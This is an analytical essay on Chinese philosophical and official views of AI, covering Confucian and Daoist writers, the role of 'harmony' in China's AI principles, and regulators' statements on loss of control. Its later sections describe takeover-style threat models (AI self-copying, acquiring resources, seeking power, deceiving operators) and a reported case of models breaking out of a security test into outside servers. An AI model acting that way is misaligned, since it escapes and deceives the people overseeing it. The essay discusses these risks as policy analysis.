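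Much of his argument is about relationships between people. He takes Confucius to mean that we become human by recognising other people as human, and he fears that an AI that met every need would leave people with no use for one another. He also objects to a benevolent super-AI, because people would survive under its protection but lose control of their own existence. His partly Confucian remedy is a world system he calls Tianxia ("all under heaven"), in which states would put reducing the harm they do each other ahead of pursuing their own gains, and nobody's life would improve unless everybody's did. He thinks this system could enforce limits on dangerous technology.

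According to the harmony explanation, someone who thinks like Zhao should be less worried about AI. But Zhao wants harmony among people so that they can stop the machine in time.

### The family as the thing at risk

Chunsong Gan expresses a similar fear in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence, Emotion, and Order* (2021). He worries that AI and biotechnology will change how people conceive and bear children, and so damage the kinship-based society that Confucians hold as an ideal. He is also horrified by the prospect of self-aware robots. He writes that nobody can predict what goals they would set themselves or how they would use their physical and mental superiority to protect their interests. He takes the risk of losing control of AI as seriously as Western writers do.

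If society cannot avoid conscious machines, Gan wants them to have emotions, above all affection for family. Zhao thinks emotions would make them more dangerous. The disagreement matters because family affection is partial. A robot nurse that loved the old woman in its care as its own grandmother might look after her devotedly, but it might also take a neighbour's medicine when hers ran out. Graded love, which is strongest towards family, has always caused this problem among people, and Confucians rely on ritual, law and a sense of what is right to contain it. Gan's robots would need these constraints too.

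Unlike both men, Xianglong Zhang thinks the first signs of machine consciousness may already exist. He combines Confucianism with phenomenology, a European school of philosophy that studies first-person experience, and holds that consciousness is a way of existing in time. He sees "the seeds of consciousness" in programs based on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, because they learn for themselves and improve towards a result, but he considers them still far from a human mind.

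Zhang's advice is mainly social. He thinks people should stop believing that technology is supreme and rebuild families, kin organisations and Confucian communities, so that human kindness and wisdom can "tame" AI. He could be right that a child with attentive parents and cousins next door will depend less on a chatbot. But it is hard to see how strong families would restrain a system in a distant data centre that had begun to pursue its own goals.

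### A Daoist and a Buddhist

Fei Gai, who writes from the perspective of religious Daoism, is the most optimistic of the group. According to the excerpt in Big Think, Daoists of the inner alchemy school replaced the plants in their diet with crystals and metals, hoping to make their bodies as durable as what they ate. A silicon mind is less alien to people with that ambition. Gai suggests that a superintelligence could help humans transcend their limits sooner, and that Daoists might one day add "Digital Celestials" to their ranks of immortals. She sees little point in teaching it human values, since nobody knows how consciousness arises in people or machines. Traditional belief does make Gai less afraid of AI, but that belief is Daoist and does not involve harmony or Confucius.

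Fenghe Liu, who writes from a Buddhist standpoint, does not worry about conscious machines because he thinks they are impossible. In his view, consciousness arises only from Being, the fundamental nature of everything in the universe, and a machine merely extends human abilities. He sees the danger in human ignorance and selfishness. Trying to fix the world's problems without addressing these is, he thinks, like drawing water with a bamboo basket, and he would rather people work on their own awakening than on AI's values.

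Not every Daoist shares Gai's enthusiasm. Robin Wang, another contributor, said that AI would be at odds with the *dao* if it cut people off from nature. Her later essay, *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human* (2026), is more concerned with people than with machines. In it she discusses a line from the *Daodejing*, the classic attributed to Laozi, that the bright *dao* appears dim. She concludes from this that the deepest things do not dazzle, and that asking whether humans are smarter than machines is the wrong question.

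| Contributor | Tradition | Standing of AI | View of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chenyang Li | Confucian | A thing at first, and a moral agent to some degree if it can make ethical decisions | Expects people to lose their special status, not their lives; fears a robot arms race |
| Chunsong Gan | Confucian | A threat to kinship, which should have family affection if it becomes conscious | A serious danger if machines become self-aware |
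| Tingyang Zhao | Confucian ideas and the *I Ching*, with some Daoism and Buddhism | A tool until it is self-aware, and a ruler after that | Could end civilisation; would ban AI that can reflect on itself |
| Xianglong Zhang | Confucian, with phenomenology | May already hold the seeds of consciousness | Makes no forecast; wants families and communities to tame AI |
| Fei Gai | Religious Daoist | A possible higher being, like an immortal | Optimistic |
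| Fenghe Liu | Buddhist | An extension of human abilities that can never be conscious | Locates the danger in human ignorance and selfishness |

Song's claim that rejecting human supremacy calms people may hold for some of these writers, but Gan and Zhao, who express the plainest fears of self-aware machines, both argue from Confucian ideas. The Daoist and the Buddhist seem calmest. Li is also fairly calm, but at least as much because he trusts good design as because of any belief that AI is a friend.

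### Yi Zeng's symbiosis and his warnings

Yi Zeng, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also worked on the Beijing AI Principles, wrote the final chapter of the Chinese edition. The chapter's title describes a harmonious, symbiotic society of humans and AI. Zeng had already written a set of Harmonious AI Principles, and nobody in the field is more closely associated with the language of harmony, so the harmony explanation should apply to him if it applies to anyone.

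Yet in May 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July he told the United Nations Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction both now and in the long term. He added that people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them.

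*Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, the slides from a talk Zeng gave in 2020, helps to explain how he can believe both things. It describes three possible relationships between humans and AI, in which AI is a tool, a partner, or a competitor and enemy. Zeng attributes the last view to most Western countries. He traces harmony to Confucius, quoting the *Analects* on being in harmony yet different, and extends it from the self, the family and the state to relations between humans and AI. He also cites the Japanese idea of *wa* and the African philosophy of ubuntu, so he does not treat harmony as unique to China or to Confucians. He explains a classical phrase about pulling together as being on "Noah's ark for a shared future", which suggests that he expects danger as well as cooperation.

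In the same slides, Zeng bluntly criticizes AI already in use. Food delivery companies in China used planning software that kept shortening the time allowed for each trip, on the reasoning that if one rider could go faster, so could the rest. Riders broke traffic rules to keep up, or lost money. Zeng says the software does not know what it means to kill people. He also attacks classroom cameras that read pupils' emotions, and imagines a child who grew up under them building a technology to save people from AI surveillance.

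The case of the riders counts against Zhao's view that a machine without self-awareness is never truly dangerous. The software put lives at risk because its goal was badly chosen and managers accepted its results, even though it had no interests of its own. Zeng quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want.

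The symbiosis Zeng describes is something people have yet to build. He thinks present machines understand too little to be anyone's partner, and that future ones could destroy us if we fail to build the right relationship with them. For him, the fear of catastrophe is a reason to pursue harmony, whereas the harmony explanation holds that a belief in harmony removes the fear.

Zeng's positions are in tension when he turns to method. In 2025 Zeng and several colleagues proposed co-alignment, in which humans and AI adapt to each other. Humans keep the final decision, while AI develops self-awareness, self-reflection and empathy so that it looks after human well-being on its own initiative. Zhao wants to prohibit AI that can reflect on itself. Zeng hopes that a system which understands itself will come to understand others and care about them, as children usually do, but Zhao expects it to discover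 that its interests differ from ours. The *Analects* cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how such a system would behave. A mistake might also be impossible to correct.

Zeng shows that a person can sincerely hold the view of AI that is supposed to remove the fear and still be afraid. One scientist is not enough to refute a claim about a population, though. Zeng has spent years thinking about risks that most people never consider, and an ordinary person who likes the idea of harmony may well be calmer than he is.

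### Confucians against AI companions

Zeng describes a symbiosis between humanity and AI in general, but many Confucians are more doubtful about AI in the home, where their ethics is most demanding. A passage in the *Analects* applies closely to care robots. Confucius complains that people now call a son filial if he feeds his parents, though we also feed dogs and horses, and without reverence it is hard to see the difference. By this standard, if a robot brings a mother her meals on time for years but feels no reverence, its care is hard to distinguish from feeding an animal.

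Seok describes several scholars who make versions of this objection. Kathryn Muyskens and her colleagues, writing about care robots, and Charlene Tan, writing about spiritual education, doubt that a programmed system can form relationships with the feeling and the duties that Confucian roles require. Sor-Hoon Tan objects that each exchange with a machine may replace one with a person, and Confucians believe that people become good through dealing with other people. A newer Confucian chapter, *Confucian Philosophy Revitalized in the Digital Era*, applies the point to chatbots, which could make family relationships superficial and turn conversation into an exchange of data. In *Equilibrium and Harmony of Emotional Conflicts in Cooperation* (2022), Zhang Liwen considers sex robots with programmed emotional reactions and calls the resulting relationship "virtual".

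The objection that machines feel nothing and the objection that they replace people lead to different policies. The first would allow a future machine with real feelings, and Gan's affectionate robots might qualify. The second would apply even more strongly to such a machine, because people would find it harder to leave.

A further difficulty is that AI has no place among the five relationships. An AI cannot be a father, husband or elder brother. It might act as a minister, but a minister can resign and an AI cannot. That leaves friendship, the only one of the five that people enter by choice and as rough equals. Confucius wanted friends who were upright and truthful, and who would say unwelcome things. A company that runs a companion app has a reason to avoid saying unwelcome things to users, because it earns money when they come back. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam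 Mann et al., 2025) calls such relationships "layered", since the company that provides the AI shapes how it interacts with the user. None of the five relationships includes a third party who can change a friend's character overnight.

Earp and colleagues, who include the Hong Kong philosopher Ruiping Fan, argue that the right behaviour for an AI depends on its social role, and they do not reject AI in such roles. In one of their examples, a lonely and depressed user tells a chatbot that he has nobody to talk to, and it replies that it cannot discuss his personal life. This reply would be a serious failure in a mental health app but may be a sensible boundary in a maths tutor. Confucians should find this reasoning familiar, because they also judge conduct by the role each party plays.

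Daniel Bell, another contributor to the Chinese edition, offers the most practical proposal in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction* (2026), an essay for Georgetown University. He says that Confucians should welcome care robots if they give old or disabled people more good time with their loved ones. Because patients may come to believe they have an emotional bond with the machine, he suggests that designers could make the robots ugly instead of cute.

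Bell's suggestion of using looks to discourage attachment is plausible, since a company that sells robot seals with big eyes already uses looks to create it. But it might not work, because people grow fond of battered cars and ugly dogs. In 2007 the Washington Post reported that an American army officer had stopped a test of a mine-clearing robot because he thought it inhumane. The robot had kept crawling as it lost its legs one by one. Li cites the story as a sign that people will extend moral concern to machines. It also suggests that ugliness may not prevent attachment if a machine appears to suffer.

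Bell applies the same reasoning to AI teachers. Confucian teaching depends on trust, personal example and shared rituals, which for him include eating, drinking and singing after class. A machine can offer none of this, so he would accept AI teachers only where there are no human ones. He is happier about self-driving cars, because they leave the family free to talk. In all three cases he judges the technology by how it affects relationships between people. He considers whether the machine could be a partner only to guard against the illusion that it is one.

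Some philosophers in the Confucian world are more welcoming. Heisook Kim, a Korean philosopher who heads the international federation of philosophical societies, expects AI to take roles like those of family members, more so than cats and dogs do now. In *Philosophizing in the Era of AI*, Kim (2025) argues that it may matter less than we assume whether a robot's warmth is genuine, because we can never be certain what another person feels either. This answers the objection about feeling if the objection is only that we can't be certain what a robot feels. But a daughter who visits her father has a history with him and gives up an afternoon to come, which is evidence of affection even though nobody can see into her mind, while a robot gives up nothing. Kim also warns in the same address that smart machines already steer people's desires and threaten their freedom.

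Seok is also hopeful about AI companions, and lists friend among the roles for which designers could train an AI system. Song suggests that philosophers who think in terms of relationships will favour a test devised by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which counts a machine as intelligent if it can help a person live at home independently and with dignity. A robot that passed would be the kind of carer that alarms other Confucians. The disagreement continues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Human Relations*, edited by Chandra and Fan (2025), which includes both a chapter on "universal camaraderie" with non-human others and a Confucian debate on sex robots.

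### Who was in the room

These writings show that Confucians can consistently take very different positions on AI. They can argue for giving AI a status closer to that of a person, for forbidding its most advanced forms, or for requiring that its face be ugly. Each position draws on classical ideas, and none is a plain misreading of them. A reader therefore cannot tell how much someone fears an AI catastrophe just from knowing that they are a Confucian philosopher.

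The writings cannot show what the Chinese public believes. The institute chose whom to invite, and it had already given fellowships to seven of the seventeen. Some of those it chose do not live in China. Stephen Angle, who suggests that AI might help people examine their own conduct, is an American professor at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, and Li teaches in Singapore. The selection also favours the harmony explanation, because a philosopher who thought Mencius was no help in understanding AI would have had little reason to take part.

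Most of the contributors were also giving advice and did not claim that the public already followed it. Li calls any present proposal for AI ethics tentative and says a Confucian one has yet to be worked out. Bell's title says that Confucian communism "can (and should)" shape how people deal with machines, which implies that it may not do so yet. The excerpt in Big Think warns that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can easily serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions. A robot manufacturer, for example, would have reason to quote Yao on companions but not Gan.

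## The word harmony in China's AI principles

Chinese institutions have signed documents about AI, and some writers take the word "harmony" in them as evidence of how China as a whole sees the technology. Two of these documents came out within a month of each other in 2019, and people confuse them even though they use the word differently. For example, *The Beijing AI Principles*, an online guide entry from You On AI, says that Yi Zeng's document introduced Confucian harmony as a leading value for AI, but then lists eight principles from the other document.

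### Harmony among institutions

Zeng led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released on 25 May 2019. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the text the same day. According to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), the alliance's members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

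"Beijing" here means the city, not the Chinese government. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, noted that the State Council, the country's chief administrative authority, neither wrote nor endorsed the principles. But the Ministry of Science and Technology backs the academy, and TechNode thought the ministry had very likely approved the text. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) reported that a vice-minister of science and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at the academy's annual conference in October 2019. The principles therefore seem to be acceptable to the state but not state policy.

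The word "harmony" occurs once in the fifteen principles, in the heading "Harmony and Cooperation". Under that heading, the drafters call for cooperation across disciplines, sectors, organisations and regions to "avoid malicious AI race", share experience of governing AI, and "jointly cope with the impact of AI" in a spirit of "Optimizing Symbiosis". They want harmony among the people and institutions that govern AI, and treat AI itself as something those parties have to cope with.

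When the principles came out, Zeng told Xinhua that he hoped for cooperation among "different organizations, institutions, and countries to achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis". The meaning of "symbiosis" in the principles is still somewhat uncertain, because he uses the word elsewhere for humans and AI living together. The drafters come closest to describing a partnership with machines under "Optimizing Employment", where they encourage people to explore "Human-AI coordination" and new forms of work that use human strengths. They also advise caution there about any AI that could affect a great many jobs.

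The warning about a race does have something to do with catastrophe. A company or country that fears being overtaken has a reason to skip safety tests, and its rivals then have a reason to skip theirs. The drafters don't spell this out, but it makes "Harmony and Cooperation" partly a safety measure. Two other principles deal with danger directly:

- **Control Risks** asks researchers to keep improving the reliability and "controllability" of AI systems.
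- **Long-term Planning** encourages continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) and of superintelligence.

TechNode considered the mention of superintelligence a strength of the document, and found the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had issued a few days earlier bland by comparison. The Beijing wording is still mild. The drafters say only that research "should be encouraged", without saying what might go wrong. But because the last principle addresses superintelligence, the document is poor evidence that harmony has replaced worry about it. Chinese scholars have since done research of this kind. For example, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University published a report in July 2026 on risk and ethics in the age of superintelligence.

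The official English version does not seem to have lost an idea of friendship with machines in translation. The blogger greentfrapp read the Chinese original soon after its release and, in *Beijing's AI Principles*, reported no significant difference from the English apart from some mistranslations. The blogger wrote that the harmony principle "refers to cooperation between different fields and organizations".

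The Beijing document is a proposal, not a description of what people believe. Its drafters call it "an initiative", and nearly every sentence contains the word "should". It also uses some official language, since the opening lines refer to a "community of common destiny", a foreign-policy slogan of President Xi Jinping. Zeng, at least, seems to have been sincere about the proposal. In 2025, he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge inaugurated an international research network on AI governance (AIR Net, 2025), the kind of cooperation proposed in the principle.

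### Harmony between people and machines

The other document does concern people and machines. It sets out eight principles for "responsible" AI, which a national committee of experts issued on 17 June 2019, about three weeks after the Beijing release. The Ministry of Science and Technology had established the committee, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). China Daily's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* describes its members as specialists in AI and public policy from universities and research institutes. The committee collected suggestions online before settling the text.

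This document has more authority than Zeng's. AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI rules, lists *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as a central government measure but describes the principles as "aspirational". They include no penalties. In his speech that October, the vice-minister cited them as showing China's basic attitude to developing AI responsibly.

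The official English version, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), opens with a principle headed "Harmony and Human-friendly". Under this principle, AI development should aim at human well-being, conform to human values, and "promote human-machine harmony, and serve the progress of human civilization". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), an independent version from a Stanford University project, also uses "human-machine harmony" for the Chinese *renji hexie* (人机和谐), which can hardly mean anything else. Elsewhere, the two English versions differ from each other or from the Chinese.

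| Chinese wording | Literal sense | Official English | DigiChina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 和谐友好 | harmonious and friendly | "Harmony and Human-friendly" | "Harmony and friendliness" |
| 尊重人类权益 | respect humanity's rights and interests | "respecting human rights" | "respecting human rights" |
| 消除偏见和歧视 | eliminate bias and discrimination | "eliminated as much as possible" | "eliminate bias and discrimination" |
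| 经济、社会及生态可持续发展 | sustainable economic, social and ecological development | "UN sustainable development goals" | "economically, socially, and ecologically sustainable development" |

The heading matters most for the harmony explanation. In the Chinese, it is unclear who is friendly to whom, and *youhao* (友好) is also the ordinary word in "user-friendly". The official translator added "human", which makes friendliness a quality of the machine, like ease of use. Some scholars start from "friendship" instead, which suggests a much warmer relationship.

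Human-machine harmony in this principle is also mostly one-sided. The cook adjusts every ingredient in Yan Ying's soup, but here the AI has to conform to human values and serve human civilisation, while people owe it nothing in return. This resembles the careful use of things more than companionship. The committee also devoted a separate principle to "Safety and Controllability", and in the last of the eight principles it required "continuous research and foresight" on the potential risks of more advanced AI.

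### From a heading to half a sentence

The same committee issued more detailed rules, the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, on 25 September 2021. Harmony no longer has its own heading. In the Chinese text, the word appears in the first article, in a list of general aims with fairness, justice and safety. It appears again in half a sentence under "advancing human well-being", where the committee asks people who work with AI to promote *renji hexie youhao* (人机和谐友好), harmony and friendliness between humans and machines. The committee gave the idea less space than before but made it explicit that the friendliness is between people and machines.

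Three items later, people get the right to decide whether to accept an AI service, to leave an interaction whenever they like, and to stop an AI system at any time, so that AI "always" remains under human control. Humans also bear final responsibility for what happens. A person can be on good terms with a machine that she may switch off at will, as she can with a car. But these conditions exclude the case that worries people most, in which the machine prevents her from switching it off.

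The committee also asked people to learn about ethical risks and neither underestimate nor exaggerate them. Managers must practise "bottom-line thinking", a party expression for preparing for the worst case, and set up early-warning systems. Suppliers must be ready to help intervene when a system goes wrong. These are sensible instructions for handling a dangerous tool, and none of them depends on AI being benevolent.

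Harmony between people and machines is harder to find in the documents China later wrote for foreign governments. The foreign ministry issued a position paper on AI ethics in 2022. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026), a survey of Chinese thinking on AI ethics, quotes the position paper's main commitments as a "people-centered" approach and "AI for good". In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the ministry warns early on of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges".

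The Initiative evidently draws on the 2019 principles. In the Chinese text, its first proposal repeats three phrases from the old harmony principle almost word for word: the common well-being of humanity as the goal, social security and human rights and interests as the precondition, and the progress of human civilisation. The proposal omits the words about harmony between humans and machines that stood between those phrases in 2019.

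China was still using the Initiative in November 2025, when it submitted the text to a United Nations commission, as UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025) records. In a July 2026 speech printed in People's Daily (2026), Xi raised questions that countries must answer together, including how humans should get along with machines once machines begin to think. The word harmony still appears on ceremonial occasions. The organisers of the 2025 Beijing Forum, an academic conference, wrote in Peking University's *The Harmony of Civilizations and Prosperity for All* that people must use intelligent technologies "with a spirit of harmony and coexistence", but the forum's theme was coexistence between civilisations.

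### Are the documents Confucian?

Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, make the best-developed case that they are. Pascale Fung, an AI researcher in Hong Kong, and Hubert Etienne compared the national principles of June 2019 with the ethics guidelines an expert group wrote for the European Union. They did not use the Beijing principles.

Their argument begins with ideas of government. Confucian philosophy, as they describe it, favours rule *for* the people by virtuous and competent leaders over rule *by* the people. Such leaders guide their subjects towards the good and do not have to draw up long lists of prohibitions. Europe's guidelines come out of the Enlightenment and the memory of totalitarianism, so they protect individuals against specific harms, including harms by the state. Fung and Etienne find the difference in the texts:

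- European AI "must" be fair, whereas the Chinese should eliminate discrimination "as much as possible".
- The Europeans require transparency, while the Chinese are to improve it continuously.
- On fairness, the Europeans name groups of people who suffer discrimination, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. The Chinese want to upgrade whole industries and narrow the gaps between regions.
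- On privacy, Europeans want protection from companies and the state, whereas the Chinese principles protect people only from companies and other private parties.

Together, these are good evidence that the two groups had different ideas of what a principle is for. I think the privacy example is the most telling, though the paper explains it by a Confucian habit of trusting the heads of the state and the family, which has more to do with hierarchy than with harmony.

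Some of the textual evidence appears only in the official English translation, the one version Fung and Etienne cite. The words "as much as possible" are not in the Chinese, where the committee simply says to eliminate bias and discrimination. Fung and Etienne also take the word "vigilance" as a sign of virtue ethics, which focuses on good character, but the Chinese sentence calls only for finding and resolving risks promptly. The Chinese text does have the contrast on transparency and the constant use of "promote", but it is noticeably firmer than the version they analysed.

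Fung and Etienne's account of harmony is also questionable. They define it as a balance that people achieve by controlling extreme passions to avoid conflict, and say that it leaves little room for binding rules. Yan Ying would have recognised the idea of balance, but he praised ministers for contradicting the duke. The Ethical Norms, published about three months after Fung and Etienne consulted their sources, include both harmony and strict prohibitions. It is also not quite right to say that the Chinese approach deals only with present AI, since the last of the eight principles calls for research on the risks of future AI.

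Di Toro finds Confucian ideas in the Ethical Norms too, citing harmony, friendliness, and the demand that developers practise self-reflection and self-discipline. She shows that "human–computer harmony" is consistent with the *Analects*, and she could well be right that the drafters liked the resemblance. But consistency is weak evidence of Confucian influence, since a Quaker could also endorse friendliness and self-examination.

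A larger difficulty is that China's AI principles have much in common with everyone else's. Fung and Etienne themselves report the two main surveys of AI ethics codes. Jobin and colleagues sorted the principles in 84 documents into eleven groups, and Fjeld and colleagues found eight themes in 36 influential documents, which they thought were converging. Fairness, privacy, safety and accountability appear in both European and Chinese documents. Fung and Etienne answer that people may agree on a word and mean different things by it, and their privacy example supports this. But people may also use different words and mean much the same thing. Apart from the word harmony itself, the harmony principle asks for human well-being, respect for human values, and no misuse, which a European committee could have endorsed without knowing any Confucian thought.

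The likely readership also affects what can be concluded from the wording. The official English version of the Beijing principles suggested to greentfrapp that the drafters had an international audience in mind. TechNode observed that Chinese companies had mostly talked about AI ethics in Chinese, so foreigners hadn't noticed. Zeng told Xinhua that the principles showed a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". The international audience explains the decision to publish the Beijing principles in English more than it explains their wording, which was much the same in both languages. Its effect on the wording of the national principles is easy to see, because the official English mentions the UN goals and human rights where the Chinese text is less specific.

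Bing Song's account is the hardest to reconcile with the harmony explanation. She would like harmony to become a foundational value for AI, meaning one that expresses what a society is really trying to achieve, as opposed to a working principle such as transparency. But in introducing the English volume of the philosophers' essays, she wrote that the European Union had declared its values to be human rights, democracy and the rule of law, while the United States, China and Singapore had articulated competitiveness, maximising wealth and global strategic leadership.

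Her list puts China and Singapore, both Confucian-heritage societies, beside the United States, which is not one. If she is right, a shared interest in winning explains more about national AI strategies than a shared philosophy does. The two aims can appear in the same article. *Beyond the AI race*, an August 2026 opinion piece from Tsinghua CISS, begins with the rapid advance of Chinese AI models and discusses whether the leading nations can turn competition into cooperation.

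### The political history of "harmony"

Fung and Etienne also recall that modern China spent much of its history trying to get rid of Confucianism. In the May Fourth Movement of 1919, reformers wanted "Mr. Science" and "Mr. Democracy" to replace "Mr. Confucius" because they blamed traditional values for the nation's weakness. The Communist Party later made class struggle its guiding idea, which left little room for harmony.

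Harmony returned to politics as a slogan in 2004, when, Di Toro notes, President Hu Jintao began to promote a "harmonious society". China's economy had been growing very fast, and the leadership was worried about the gap between rich and poor, land seizures and local protests. In a 2005 speech, Hu described such a society as one with democracy and the rule of law, fairness and justice, honesty and friendliness, vitality, stability and order, and harmony between people and nature. He was describing a well-run country, and many officials probably cared most about order.

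The national AI principles begin with "harmony and friendliness" and continue with "fairness and justice". Chinese officials who served under Hu Jintao would have heard these words in many speeches, so a drafter could have chosen them without consulting the *Analects*. The party did, however, have good reason to choose a Hu-era slogan that sounded classical. "People-centred", the phrase that now leads most Chinese documents on AI, was also one of Hu's slogans.

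Chinese internet users soon gave harmony another meaning. When censors deleted a post in the name of a harmonious society, people said that it had "been harmonised" (*bei hexie*, 被和谐). They also wrote "river crab" (*hexie*, 河蟹), which sounds almost the same, partly to get past filters and partly to make fun of the censors. The joke works only if readers know the official word and don't take it at face value. Fung and Etienne describe censorship from the government's side, writing that a Confucian society does not tolerate disinformation, "whether it is about Covid-19 or AI", because it spreads discord. Censorship makes it harder to measure Chinese fear of AI from what people post, since censors might remove alarming posts.

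A single AI system can also involve both senses of harmony. TechNode thought the Beijing principles were written in good faith, but found them hard to take seriously when the government was building mass surveillance aimed at particular ethnic groups and Chinese researchers had published work on models that could identify ethnicity. An official could describe such a system as serving social harmony, but a person under its cameras would have little reason to see AI as a partner.

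Harmony has remained in the official vocabulary under Xi, who took over the party in 2012. Harmony and friendliness are both among the party's twelve "core socialist values". Di Toro finds that Xi, whose language is more assertive, uses the word harmony less often than Hu did, though it is still important. Meanwhile, the party has promoted traditional culture much more openly. Xi visited Confucius's home town in 2013 and spoke at a conference for the philosopher's anniversary in 2014. In July 2021 he called on the party to combine Marxism with China's fine traditional culture. The committee published its Ethical Norms less than three months later.

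Experts who drafted principles for the state in these years had good reason to include the word "harmony", which was classical, socialist and inoffensive to foreigners, whatever they thought about machines. The phrase "human-machine harmony" in the 2019 principles and the 2021 Norms is therefore best read as official framing. The controls around it are better read as proposals, since the committee is telling developers and managers how to behave. Neither document contains any claim about what Chinese people believe. Some committee members may have chosen the conventional phrase because they sincerely hope for harmony with machines.

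The foreign ministry's two documents are meant to tell other governments what China stands for, which makes them official framing almost by definition. The missing phrase is therefore informative. If harmony with machines were a settled Chinese conviction, the Initiative would have been a natural place to present it, since the party was then promoting traditional culture at home and abroad. The drafters kept the wording on either side of the phrase but left the phrase out.

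## Official Chinese statements on losing control of AI

The foreign ministry's 2023 initiative did not specify the "unpredictable risks" of AI. Since 2024, other officials and party writers have described AI systems that escape human control, and some describe a contest for power between people and machines. According to the harmony explanation, seeing AI as a rival for power is a Western way of thinking.

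### The regulator's three frameworks

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guided the drafting of the first AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024. According to a Reuters report on NDTV, this was the first explicit Chinese account of how people might lose control of AI. The framework does not rule out an AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks external power, and so competes with humans for control. Most of these steps would make the system harder to stop. With its own money or computing power, it would no longer depend on its operators, and with copies elsewhere it could survive the loss of any one machine.

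The drafters present AI as a rival in this passage. A defender of the harmony explanation could answer that they took the scenario from foreign researchers, who had worried about self-copying and power-seeking machines for years. That may well be true, but the drafters chose to include the scenario and made it more alarming a year later.

In the expanded version of September 2025, which Mint (2026) quotes in an article from the Wall Street Journal, the drafters added that AI might first undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence". Such a leap might not give a regulator time to notice the danger and tighten the rules. The drafters also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In an interpretation on the regulator's website, experts later explained that this principle guards against a loss of control that threatens human survival and development, and referred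 to a possible "AI breaking loose". The interpretation is not a rule, but the regulator chose to publish it.

The regulator published the next update on 14 September 2026. According to Mint's summary, the drafters now said that AI was increasingly able to act on people's behalf, interact with the physical world and deceive. Deception matters for control because operators cannot correct a fault that a system hides from them. The drafters also described deception as something AI does today, whereas they had described self-copying and power-seeking as future possibilities.

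Between these two versions, in May 2026, the regulator and other authorities issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with much less supervision than chatbots. Developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The authorities list "operational loss of control" among the dangers, alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, but they mean it in the everyday sense, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. The rules are equally compatible with seeing AI as a future rival or as unreliable software.

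The press accounts of these documents do not mention harmony, Confucius or partnership with AI.

### Slowing down, and harmony, in the party press

In January 2026 People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, printed a conversation between one of its commentators, Peng Fei, and Yi Zeng. Zeng doubted that the current method of teaching AI human values through human feedback would work on a superintelligence. He said it would be better to slow down a little and make safety solid than to lead humanity into a danger from which it could not recover. A month later China Daily published excerpts in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), and the editors added that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's own.

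In one of his questions to Zeng, Peng says that some developed countries have their foot flat on the accelerator, which makes the danger look like other countries' fault. Zeng also recommends the foreign ministry's initiative to the rest of the world. The newspaper could therefore print a warning about superintelligence that also promoted Chinese policy.

Harmony does appear in the party press. In June 2026 the party journal Hongqi Wengao published a set of articles on what people need more of as AI grows stronger. The editors hoped that readers would embrace the technology rationally and promote *renji hexie gongsheng* (人机和谐共生), the harmonious coexistence of humans and machines. This phrase is close to the wording of the 2019 principles, and a proponent of the harmony explanation could cite it as support.

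The first article under that note, by Yang Jianlei, gives a different reason for calm. Yang argues that AI is neither a mysterious "digital life" nor another mind independent of humans, and that people panic about machines replacing them because they don't understand the technology. He appeals to Marxist historical materialism, in which the tools of production measure how far an economy has developed, and classes AI as a new tool of production. He does call the machines in modern factories active collaborators, but adds that AI has no consciousness, moral judgement or responsibility of its own. Because he thinks AI has no mind of its own, he doesn't see it as a rival, but by the same reasoning it can't be a friend either.

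### Xi Jinping's question and his answer

Xi Jinping put four questions to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the first about getting along with thinking machines. The verb he used, *xiangchu* (相处), is the ordinary one for getting along with neighbours or colleagues, so the question is the most relational wording about AI from any senior official. But he also said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that authorities should pay attention both to risks within AI itself and to risks from its use.

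The only classical language in the main points of Xi's speech is about cooperation between countries. He called for better global governance in the spirit of *hezhong gongji* (和衷共济), a phrase for pulling together in difficulty. It contains the character for harmony, and its two halves go back to the *Book of Documents* and the *Guoyu*, the collection in which Shi Bo complains about sameness. *Gongji* originally meant crossing a river together, and Xi applies it to the states that have to govern AI.

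On 4 November, People's Daily printed the question about thinking machines again, at the start of an article on building the people's "line of defence" in cybersecurity. The author, at least, used the question to introduce a discussion of security.

About a week after the speech, Xi's ideas appeared in a commentary on the website of Qiushi, the party's theoretical journal, under the byline Zhong Yan. The commentary responded to a disclosure by the American company OpenAI that two of its models had broken out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong writes that something humanity had long feared has finally happened, and compares the models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers. He explains Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the whole earth into paperclips because that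 is its only goal, and concludes that a system can be dangerous without any malice.

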